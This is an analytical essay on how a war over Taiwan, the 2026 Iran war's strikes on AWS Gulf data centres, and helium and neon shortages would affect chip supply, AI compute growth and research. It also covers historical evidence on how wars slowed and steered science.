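Taiwan is so densely built that many military targets are close to industry, and Bloomberg Economics thinks even precise weapons may unavoidably damage the fabs. TSMC has six major fabs in the Hsinchu Science Park alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*, a researcher at the bureau that runs the park said that one missile there would cut world output by 6% to 10% and stop iPhone production for several years. Bloomberg Economics estimates about the same loss of output for a whole war, so the figure is hard to believe for a single missile, though more reasonable as a guess at the cost of losing the entire park.

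If the fabs were destroyed, restoring power and lifting sanctions would bring back very little chip production. Somebody would have to build new plants, in Taiwan or elsewhere, and train people to run them. China would gain no chip production by winning, and its companies would lose the chips they buy from TSMC.

### The $10 trillion estimate

Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (January 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of a war, about $10 trillion. The 2026 version estimates $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. A year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output, which works out to nearly $6 trillion.

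| Change in output in the first year | War between the US and China | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |

The Bloomberg Economics estimate adds up losses from chip shortages, lost trade and financial panic. It assumes that industries that use chips cut output in line with chip supply, because a car or a phone can't ship with a part missing. Losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (which compute, unlike memory chips) and 31% for less advanced ones. In the war case, China also stops its own exports. Trade between the United States and China falls to zero, American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia lose capacity.

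Bloomberg Economics calculates losses over a full year so that the scenarios can be compared, although it considers a war of a few months plausible and expects that a real blockade would end much sooner. It bases the 40% it assumes for Taiwan on other modern wars. The estimate is lower because it assumes that the war stays in Asia, that neither power strikes the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It also leaves out any Chinese ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15%.

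None of these numbers measures the loss to AI. A 62% cut in advanced capacity understates the loss of AI processors, nearly all of which come from TSMC. Much of the other 38% belongs to companies that could in principle make AI processors but aren't set up to. The estimate may also understate the financial damage, as Bloomberg Economics acknowledges, because so much of the American stock market's value now depends on hopes for AI. A crash would hurt AI development a great deal once companies needed lenders to pay for new fabs, but less before then, while there were few chips to buy.

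### How long rebuilding would take

Predictions of the recovery time differ widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. Twenty months could conceivably be enough to match TSMC's best process in a few plants if Samsung or Intel is already close behind. However, a Taiwanese research firm expects TSMC to keep its lead until at least 2032, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. Twenty months looks too short to replace TSMC's output. A new fab typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of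 Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 supports the longer figure. Demand jumped as countries came out of lockdown, and companies invested heavily in response. Bloomberg Economics' 2024 article counts $181 billion of new foreign investment projects in electronics and electrical equipment in 2022, up from $48 billion in 2020. Yet the shortage mostly ended because demand for phones and computers fell, before many of the new plants were making chips. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, and it took between four and five years to reach mass production. All of this happened in peacetime, with TSMC's own engineers available. After a war, many companies would be ordering the same machines from ASML and hiring from the same small pool of experienced engineers. Governments might waive permits and pay for night shifts, but that wouldn't increase the number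 of those engineers.

Fifteen years at the level of the early 2000s seems too pessimistic, though. According to the same Tom's Hardware article, Taiwan made 69% of the most advanced logic chips in 2022 and South Korea made the other 31%, while Taiwan's share of the oldest types was only 30%. Production could fall that far only if fabs elsewhere also stopped for lack of Taiwanese materials and parts. Some would stop, which Bloomberg Economics allows for in its war case, but they would have strong reasons to find other suppliers well before fifteen years were up. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, a reasonable guess is that production would begin to recover in the second or third year, as designers moved their chips to Samsung and Intel, and that most of the lost volume would return after five to eight years.

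Moving a chip design to Samsung or Intel takes time because engineers have to redraw it for the new manufacturer's process, make new masks, and then raise the share of chips that work. Both companies would also have contracts with other customers.

### What a cutoff does to the compute stock

A small calculation gives a rough delay. Let the compute stock be 1 when the cutoff begins, and suppose it would otherwise triple every year. Planned additions are then 2 in the first year and 6 in the second. If the cutoff leaves 10% of them, 0.2 and 0.6 arrive, so the stock after two years is 1.8 where the plan was 9. Without the cutoff it would have reached 1.8 after

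ln 1.8 / ln 3 ≈ 0.54 years.

After two years of the cutoff, the stock is at the level it would have reached in about half a year without the cutoff, so the delay is about 1.5 years.

The 10% represents the share of leading-edge production outside Taiwan. An amateur simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, also assumes that 10% or less of the former supply would remain.

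Growth has slowed a little since 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate. Planned additions then become 1.5 and 3.75, the stock after two years is 1.525 instead of the planned 6.25, and the delay is again about 1.5 years. With the 3.3-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, an earlier estimate, the delay is 1.4 years, so the growth rate has little effect on the delay over two years.

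The surviving share and the length of the cutoff matter far more. If the stock normally grows by a factor g each year, and a share f of planned additions still arrives for T years, then

delay = T − ln(1 + f(gᵀ − 1)) / ln g.

With g at 2.5, the delay in years is:

| Chips that still arrive | 1-year cutoff | 2-year cutoff | 5-year cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% of the first year's plan, with no growth afterwards | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
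| 10% of each year's plan | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 38% of each year's plan | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The 38% row uses Bloomberg Economics' figure for advanced capacity outside Taiwan, as if all of it could make AI chips from the first day. The second and third rows both start with 10% but are two years apart after five years. In the third row, the surviving fabs expand as fast as the whole industry had planned to, which is hard to believe during a war.

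The calculation doesn't account for chips wearing out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its count of the stock, on the grounds that growth makes them a small part of the total. That is reasonable in normal times but less so in a cutoff, when most of the available chips would be old. Even so, if 10% of chips failed each year, the delay in the original example would rise only to about 1.6 years.

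The recovery after the cutoff affects the delay much more. If growth is again 2.5 and Taiwan's fabs return after two years at the full level once planned for the third, most of the stock would be new again within a year, and the delay would shrink to about five months. If production instead returns only to its level in the year before the crisis and grows from there at the old rate, the delay is 2.2 years at the end of the third year and rises slowly toward three. A blockade that leaves the fabs intact would probably cause a delay between these two. Destroying the fabs would cause a longer delay than either.

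A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so builders would finish many sites during the cutoff and have few chips to put in them. This would help the recovery, because the buildings and power would be ready when chips came back.

### From lost compute to lost capability

A 1.5-year delay in compute needn't delay AI capabilities by 1.5 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to convert a compute delay into a capability delay. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the time people take to do the software tasks that the system completes with 50% success. AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

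Their model has two equations. Time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how good the algorithms are:

Y = F(AC).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute E of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues derive from the steady growth of both time horizon and compute that the two growth rates are proportional, so if growth in compute halves, growth in time horizon halves too.

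Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. The logarithm of time horizon was close to linear in the logarithm of compute, and a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within them (95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had been trained). They don't regard the test as decisive because it covered only two families.

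They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI that can do a month-long task with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

In the Taiwan example with 2.5-fold growth, the model has both the compute stock and time horizon growing at 23% of their usual rates (on a logarithmic scale) for two years. Time horizon rises by a factor of 1.7 over that period, compared with about 11 normally. Because the model ties capability so closely to compute, both are delayed by 1.5 years.

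That is probably too long, for three reasons. First, leading developers could take a larger share of existing chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic went from about 17.5% of the world's running compute to half of it during the cutoff, their compute would still grow 4.4-fold in two years. At OpenAI's recent pace, it would have grown sixteenfold, so their delay would be a little under a year.

Second, algorithmic progress wouldn't slow immediately, because researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had. Whitfill and colleagues set this lag aside because it lasts only months while compute is growing fast. But in their equations the lag gets longer as compute growth slows, and with growth at 23% of its normal rate, it would be about four times as long.

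Third, the main version of the model has no role for researchers, human or AI. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving growth in compute still cuts growth in time horizon by about 45%. AI researchers could make more difference. If they can find better algorithms without more compute, progress could speed up even if the stock of chips stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume this won't happen, but the assumption is getting harder to defend because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading developers. However, AI researchers also need chips to run on, so a cutoff would limit their number.

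However, the delays get longer if each extra unit of compute adds less time horizon than the last. In a version of the model that allows for this, OpenAI's projected slowdown delays a week-long time horizon by seven years, compared with two years in the main version.

### Who would lose more

Bloomberg Economics expects either a war or a blockade to shrink China's economy by more than America's, but the West could lose more in AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, since the West gets its new AI chips from Taiwan. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports similar results from war games. The seizure of TSMC set American companies back significantly, and it sometimes helped China if players got the fabs running again. Compute was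 the leading reason for China's actions toward Taiwan in about a third of the recent games. These results depend on what players and organisers found plausible, though, and the difficulties with captured fabs suggest that restarting them would be harder than in the games.

The United States would lose more new chips than China would, but it already has many more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A big Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

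China would take about 2.8 years to close the United States' 7.2-to-1 lead if the United States received no new chips and China's stock doubled every year on domestic production alone. It would take about 3.7 years if the United States received a fixed amount each year, equal to 10% of the world's planned additions for the first year. Doubling every year would be hard for China in a war, because its companies would lose TSMC's chips and whatever they smuggle or buy from Nvidia, and its fabs would lose foreign parts and servicing. Yadav and Reason note that developers can train advanced models on older chips, but perhaps at ten to twenty times the cost.

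The United States would probably keep its lead in compute through a short war but could lose it in a long one. Fabs outside Taiwan improve its position, though less than their number suggests. If wafers from Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the share of chip supply that survives a cutoff could start close to zero. If packaging were in place and new plants raised that share from 10% to 30%, the delay from a two-year cutoff would fall from 1.5 years to about one. TSMC's second Arizona fab should start volume production in late 2027, just as forecasters expect the danger of war to begin rising. China is building up its own chip industry in the same years, so both countries would be less dependent on Taiwan in a later war, and the balance would depend on which had expanded faster.

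## What the Iran war did to AI infrastructure and chip supply

Estimates of the effects of a Taiwan cutoff rest partly on guesses about how companies would cope. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers a partial check on those guesses. Within three days, Iranian drones had damaged Amazon data centres in two countries. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. That cut off much of the helium and natural gas that Qatar sells to Asia, including to the countries that make most of the world's advanced chips.

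### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has 39 regions worldwide, each divided into at least three availability zones. Each zone has its own buildings and power supply, so a fire or power cut in one should leave the others working. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*), so they can exchange data almost instantly.

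According to AWS's status log (2026), objects struck a data centre in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the late afternoon of 1 March, local time, and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators. About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone lost power, and a zone in Bahrain began to fail at almost the same time. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another had come down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

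Customers had trouble with rented servers, stored files and databases. For a time they couldn't start new servers anywhere in the UAE region, even in the zone that no drone had hit. AWS lists more than 100 affected services in the UAE, including Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports outages at three of the country's big banks and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app. The effects stayed mostly within the Gulf.

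AWS's forecasts for recovery kept getting longer:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery in several hours |
| 2 March | Recovery in at least a day |
| 30 April | Recovery in several months |
| 15 September | No date for the UAE, and the next update on Bahrain in early 2027 |

In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring any data that existed only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone hit first. In mid-November its log still listed both regions as disrupted. Most customers had by then moved their work to other regions, copying data they could still reach or restoring backups.

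### Why nearby backups failed

AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one entire zone, and the service passed that test, working normally until the second zone failed. A short calculation shows why nobody had planned for losing two. Suppose each of three zones has a probability p of failing in a given period, and failures are independent. The chance that at least two fail is

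3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each zone independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least two of the three is 0.03%. Independence is a fair assumption for burst pipes and faulty generators, but it fails in a war, because an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach another 100 kilometres away. If an attack has a 50% chance of disabling each zone, the chance of losing at least two is also 50%.

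According to AWS's log, customers had most of a day between the UAE losses, which Christian describes as simultaneous. Many probably used that time badly, through no fault of their own. AWS advised customers on 1 March to restart work in one of the other two UAE zones or in another region, and the second strike then disabled one of those two zones. Customers who had chosen Bahrain instead were in trouble the same morning. The healthy zones were also filling up as customers moved in, so some types of server were hard to get.

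Banks, hospitals and government bodies in the Gulf are often legally required to keep their data inside the country, and Christian notes that those customers had to wait while the local sites were down. He thinks governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad. Customers without this restriction will probably pay for copies on another continent, which makes cloud computing more expensive.

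AI developers can protect their data more easily than their hardware. A finished model is a set of files, so a company can store copies on several continents at little cost, but it can't restore burnt processors from a backup. Losing two of AWS's 39 regions was serious for the customers in them, but Amazon is so large that its total output fell little. Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and AWS's revenue reached a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter, even with both Gulf regions in trouble, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

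### Whether the strikes set back the Gulf's AI plans

The Gulf states had much larger projects under way than the sites Iran hit. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. That is close to what all the world's AI chips drew when they totaled 15 million H100-equivalents. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle, on a campus planned to reach five gigawatts.

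Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in May that the strikes had failed to change these plans:

- The money comes from state funds that can wait decades for a return. In many of the deals the Gulf state puts up the capital, so the American partner has less to lose.
- Energy in the Gulf is still cheap and plentiful.
- The Gulf is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach South Asia and return, against 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States.

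He also had some evidence that investors were staying. The Canadian investment company Brookfield had confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's state fund would go ahead, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

The point about distance is weaker than it looks. A delay of a tenth of a second matters in a video call, but not much to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, and hardly at all when an agent works on a task for hours. Training can be done far from users. Much of the evidence about Gulf intentions also comes from Gulf officials, who had good reason to reassure investors. Soliman himself reports that the big American technology companies had gone quiet and that some were waiting to see how the war ended.

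The argument that the strikes did set the region back starts with physical risk. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, as saying that physical risks to data centres in the Middle East had "increased substantially". From the third day of the war, Amazon urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East altogether. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

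Air defences stopped most of what Iran fired. Up to 6 May, by Soliman's figures, 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones got through, and he takes this to mean that defending AI data centres is feasible. But 5% is a lot when an attacker can keep trying. If each of 14 drones aimed at one site has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

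A drone that missed the Bahrain site still disabled it. A single drone would probably not destroy a gigawatt campus, which has many buildings, but the UAE fire shows that one hit can cut power well beyond the damaged rooms. Defences around the campus itself could also do better than the national average, and Soliman expects Gulf governments to consider buying them.

The delay from burying data centres would be a bigger problem than the expense. Jones quotes a bunker developer's estimate that an underground shelter for an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Ten such shelters would cost $2 billion, while Soliman puts a gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion. Underground construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. Compute is growing so fast that an extra year would be a serious disadvantage.

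By late May, the Gulf had lost some time and some of its reputation for safety, but its governments still had the money and the will to build. A pause there would shift AI development elsewhere more than delay it, because chips that can't go to Abu Dhabi can go to Texas or Norway if sites there have power for them. American grids connect new sites slowly, though, so a pause in the Gulf would probably still cause some delay worldwide.

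### What helium does in a fab

The war affected the chip plants themselves through their helium supply. Plants use helium to cool wafers because it carries heat well and doesn't burn or react with the other chemicals there. Wafers get hot during manufacture, especially while plasma, an electrically charged gas, etches circuit patterns into them. The etching machine passes helium through the narrow gap between the back of the wafer and a cooled plate, and the helium carries heat from the wafer to the plate. If a wafer gets too hot or heats unevenly, its circuits come out faulty.

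Other inert gases could replace helium, but the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. So in practice, a fab that runs short has to find more helium or use less.

Helium is mainly a by-product of natural gas processing, which is why Qatar produces a lot of both. Qatar supplied 33% of the world's helium in 2025, and the United States and Canada supplied 46%, according to *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026). Marketplace puts Qatar's share at about 30%. In addition to the closure of the strait, Iranian strikes on Qatar's plants reduced its output.

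Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imports of rare gases, the group that includes helium and neon, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Its chip industry was coming to rely on the Strait of Hormuz for one of its materials while governments were spending heavily to make chip supply safer.

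### How chipmakers got through the shortage

Existing stocks kept chipmakers supplied for the first weeks of the war. TSMC keeps large inventories, and SK hynix said early in the war that it had enough helium and enough different suppliers that there was almost no chance it would be affected. But Hutcheson, an analyst at the research company TechInsights, writes that SK hynix and Samsung had reported limited inventories, and that this didn't seem to have hurt them after ten weeks.

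Recycling stretches a stock further. If a fab uses an amount U of helium and recovers a fraction r of it, it has to buy only

(1 − r)U.

TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. At 85% recovery, only about 13% of the helium it used would have come from Qatar, even if it had bought new gas from Qatar in the same proportion as Taiwan as a whole. Raising recovery from 80% to 90% halves the amount a fab has to buy, so a three-month reserve lasts six months. Samsung, which has its own recycling system, responded to the war by investing to deploy it faster.

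New suppliers made up most of the remaining shortfall. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and related gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The American helium that went to Asia in 2026 must mostly have come from existing output and stocks, because new wells and plants could have added little so soon after the war began. A processing plant in Wyoming was still only planned in October, and the French gas company Air Liquide was still building one in Idaho for the memory maker Micron. Some other buyers must therefore have gone without or used less.

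Chipmakers could outbid those buyers because helium is a small part of a chip's cost. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected the shortage to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point each quarter for the rest of 2026. A hospital or university laboratory would find it much harder to pay several times the usual price. In October, European buyers were still scrambling to get helium, according to Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026).

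Governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last. These restrictions made Asian fabs even more dependent on American helium. The United States and Canada together accounted for 46% of 2025 supply, or about 69% of the total excluding Qatar's 33%. Their share of the helium that countries were willing to export would be larger still. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, points out that the fabs had replaced one concentrated source with another.

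The American supply was not fully secure either. The US government had sold its helium reserve to a private company in 2024, after years of trying to save money. On 23 October 2026 it added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal financing and brings closer monitoring (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). The listing doesn't restrict exports. But if the US ever followed Russia and China in keeping its helium for domestic use during a shortage, Taiwan would have few suppliers left.

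### The warnings and the record

In the spring, commentators warned that the loss of Qatari helium would stop chip production on a large scale. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, disagreed on 31 March. He had looked at nine earlier disasters in the chip industry, one of which removed half of the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the year after a disaster, chip sales were on average less than 1% above their five-year moving average. He concluded that the industry's purchasing managers are very good at finding supplies.

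An average over nine events can hide a bad one, and sales can rise because frightened customers order more chips than they need. Hutcheson acknowledges that the differences might be noise. Still, the comparison suggests that losing one material is unlikely to make sales collapse.

The record so far supports him. On its spring earnings call TSMC expected no near-term effect on its operations from the supply of materials, and by 14 May Hutcheson could find no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. That was early to judge, since an advanced chip spends roughly three months in a fab, and sales in May came partly from wafers that fabs had started before the war. Later figures are more telling:

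- In October TSMC still expected its revenue for 2026 to grow by about 44%.
- Samsung and SK hynix each sold more than $7 billion of high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter, by Bernstein's estimates.
- In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes of Washington University in St. Louis told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

These are revenue figures and one scientist's impression, not wafer counts. Higher prices can raise revenue while output falls, and with demand for AI chips so strong, a production loss of two or three percent could easily go unnoticed. Smaller companies may have had a harder time. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, and one of them had restricted its deliveries. But TSMC probably could not have grown that fast if a helium shortage had idled a large part of its fabs for long.

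### Gas and power in Taiwan and South Korea

Qatar also ships liquefied natural gas through the strait, and both Taiwan and South Korea buy it. Taiwan was more exposed because gas provides close to half of its electricity and its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. The disruption lasted months, so Taiwan must have replaced most of the missing cargoes or burned other fuels instead. Otherwise its fabs would have run short of power long before they ran short of helium.

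The replacement fuel was expensive. Liu (2026), in *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*, reports that on 18 September Taiwan's economics ministry put off a decision on electricity prices because the war had raised fuel prices and the state power company's costs. The ministry kept the existing tariff until the end of December and planned to ask first for NT$71.1 billion (about $2.24 billion) in government money. The government chose to absorb the cost, at least for 2026, so Taiwan's chipmakers felt little of the pressure from higher prices that might have led them to save power or sign contracts for other sources.

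South Korea gets a large share of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so a gas shortage threatens its memory plants less directly. Both countries are also rich enough to outbid poorer ones for gas cargoes already at sea, as European countries did after Russia cut their gas supply in 2022. That protects chipmaking by shifting the shortage to other buyers, as with helium.

### The neon scare of 2022

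Chipmakers had been through something similar four years earlier. The lasers that print all but the finest patterns on a chip run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, in Mariupol and Odesa, purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped within weeks of the invasion. Neon prices rose many times over, but the big chipmakers kept producing by using stockpiles, recycled gas and neon from other countries, especially China.

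Chipmakers were partly prepared for the 2022 neon shock. Neon prices had already jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so laser makers had cut the amount their machines needed and chipmakers had looked for more suppliers. Neon is also easier to replace than helium, because any large air-separation plant can be fitted to collect it. Air contains too little helium to collect profitably, so the helium supply depends on a small number of gas fields. Chipmakers also got through the helium shock, which was harder to manage, so their success in 2022 is less likely to have been just luck.

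### Losing a material and losing the fabs

In both gas shortages, the gas made up a small part of a chip's cost, other producers could supply it, and fabs could waste less of it. A loss of advanced chips would be much harder to make up for, partly because old processors can't be recycled into new ones. Around two thirds of the world's helium was still available without Qatar, whereas losing Taiwan would remove more than 90% of leading-edge chipmaking. AI companies could outbid phone makers for the chips still being made in Arizona and South Korea, as fabs outbid laboratories for helium, but a much smaller share of the supply would remain.

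Ships could also still reach Taiwan throughout 2026, so its fabs could replace Qatari helium with American helium. In a blockade, they would have only their reserves and recycling systems. The experience of 2026 is therefore too favourable a guide to even the mildest long blockade. It is more useful for chip plants outside Taiwan. The helium and neon episodes suggest that most of those plants would find substitutes for Taiwanese materials within months, at a higher price, whereas some forecasts of a war assume that they would stop.

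Amazon's data centres are a better, though less reassuring, guide to the effects of outright destruction. More than eight months after the first strike, Amazon still had no date for reopening either region, despite having the world's largest cloud business, plenty of money and a good supply of servers. Its customers could carry on because AWS runs the same software on similar machines in dozens of other places. A chip designed for TSMC's process has no comparable backup, and a new fab takes about twice as long to build as a data centre.

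## How past and present wars have slowed and steered research

During the 2026 shortages, companies had to cope with missing materials for a few months. War can also affect research for decades, by killing, scattering or conscripting scientists and by changing what governments pay them to study. Economists have estimated some of these effects from natural experiments, which are real events that changed conditions for some researchers but not others.

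### The First World War and the loss of foreign research

Before 1914, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) calculated these delays from the stamps that librarians put on each issue. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans and Austrians out of many conferences, in a boycott that formally ended only in 1926.

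Iaria and colleagues combined lists of the world's university professors with papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably had not seen the newer papers. A political refusal to cite the enemy would have affected old and new papers alike.

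American biochemists had relied heavily on the best foreign research, while American biologists had relied on work done at home. After 1914, the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than expected from the biologists' record. The most productive scientists lost the most output, and those who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%.

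War work and deaths don't seem to explain the gap. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they excluded chemists, who did much of the weapons research, and obituaries showed no higher death rate among scientists who had depended on foreign work. But the method removes any effect that hit all scientists equally, so the 30% is only a difference between groups, and the war's total damage to science could have been much larger.

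A similar break would be harder to enforce today because researchers can read one another's papers online within hours, but conferences are still vulnerable. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, announced a new rule, citing its duty to comply with sanctions, then withdrew it and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. By then several Chinese academic groups had discouraged their members from attending in future, according to *AI research is getting harder to separate from geopolitics* (2026).

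### Losing scientists and losing buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and the bomb damage was just as uneven. Waldinger (2016) used this variation to compare the two kinds of loss in *Bombs, brains, and science*.

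Losing 10% of its scientists to dismissal lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies). Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to bombing lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The bombed departments recovered, but the dismissals still reduced output in the long run.

Some equipment is much harder to replace than a lecture hall, though. *The returns to physical capital in knowledge production* examines fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost standard equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost specialised equipment and materials, built up over years for a particular purpose, produced substantially less for a long time. In a newer version of the study, *The returns to physical capital* (2026), Baruffaldi and Gaessler treat Waldinger's finding as typical of equipment that anyone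 can buy again.

By this distinction, an AI processor is standard equipment, while a leading-edge fab is much more like the specialised laboratory, because its engineers spend years tuning the machines to one process. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs and also killed or scattered those engineers, Waldinger's results suggest that recovery would take far longer than if the engineers remained, which strengthens the case for evacuating them.

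### What American war contracts built

The United States built up its research during the Second World War. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to pay universities and companies for military research. Their organisation became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) a year later. It signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

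Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all the contracts of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and traced patents from 1930 to 1970. They grouped the patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compared clusters where the OSRD had paid for a large share of patents in the 1940s with clusters where it had paid for few or none. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, and by 1960 were at ten times their prewar level.

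Patents that built directly on the war inventions don't account for this growth, nor do patents by the companies and inventors who had held the contracts. Continued federal money helped, but the growth didn't depend on it. New companies started up in the funded counties, others moved in, and inventors learned from their neighbours. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward electronics and communications.

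Some of the local growth may have come at the expense of other counties, since an engineer who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, for example, was no longer inventing in Ohio. Gross and Sampat reply that American patenting pulled far ahead of foreign patenting in the same technologies. But much of the industrial world was rebuilding after the war, which would have widened the gap anyway.

How a government mobilises may matter as much as how much it spends. In the First World War, mobilisation pulled American scientists out of their laboratories and disrupted universities and companies. In the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) mostly sent money to the laboratories, and the research groups that formed there could outlast the war. A country that drafts its AI engineers should expect something closer to the disruption of the First World War.

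### Russia after 2022

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has lost chips, people and scientific contacts. Its imports of processors and other chips for AI were 84% below their prewar level in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of the remaining imports, up from 22% in 2021. Grey-market imports have since fallen too, from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

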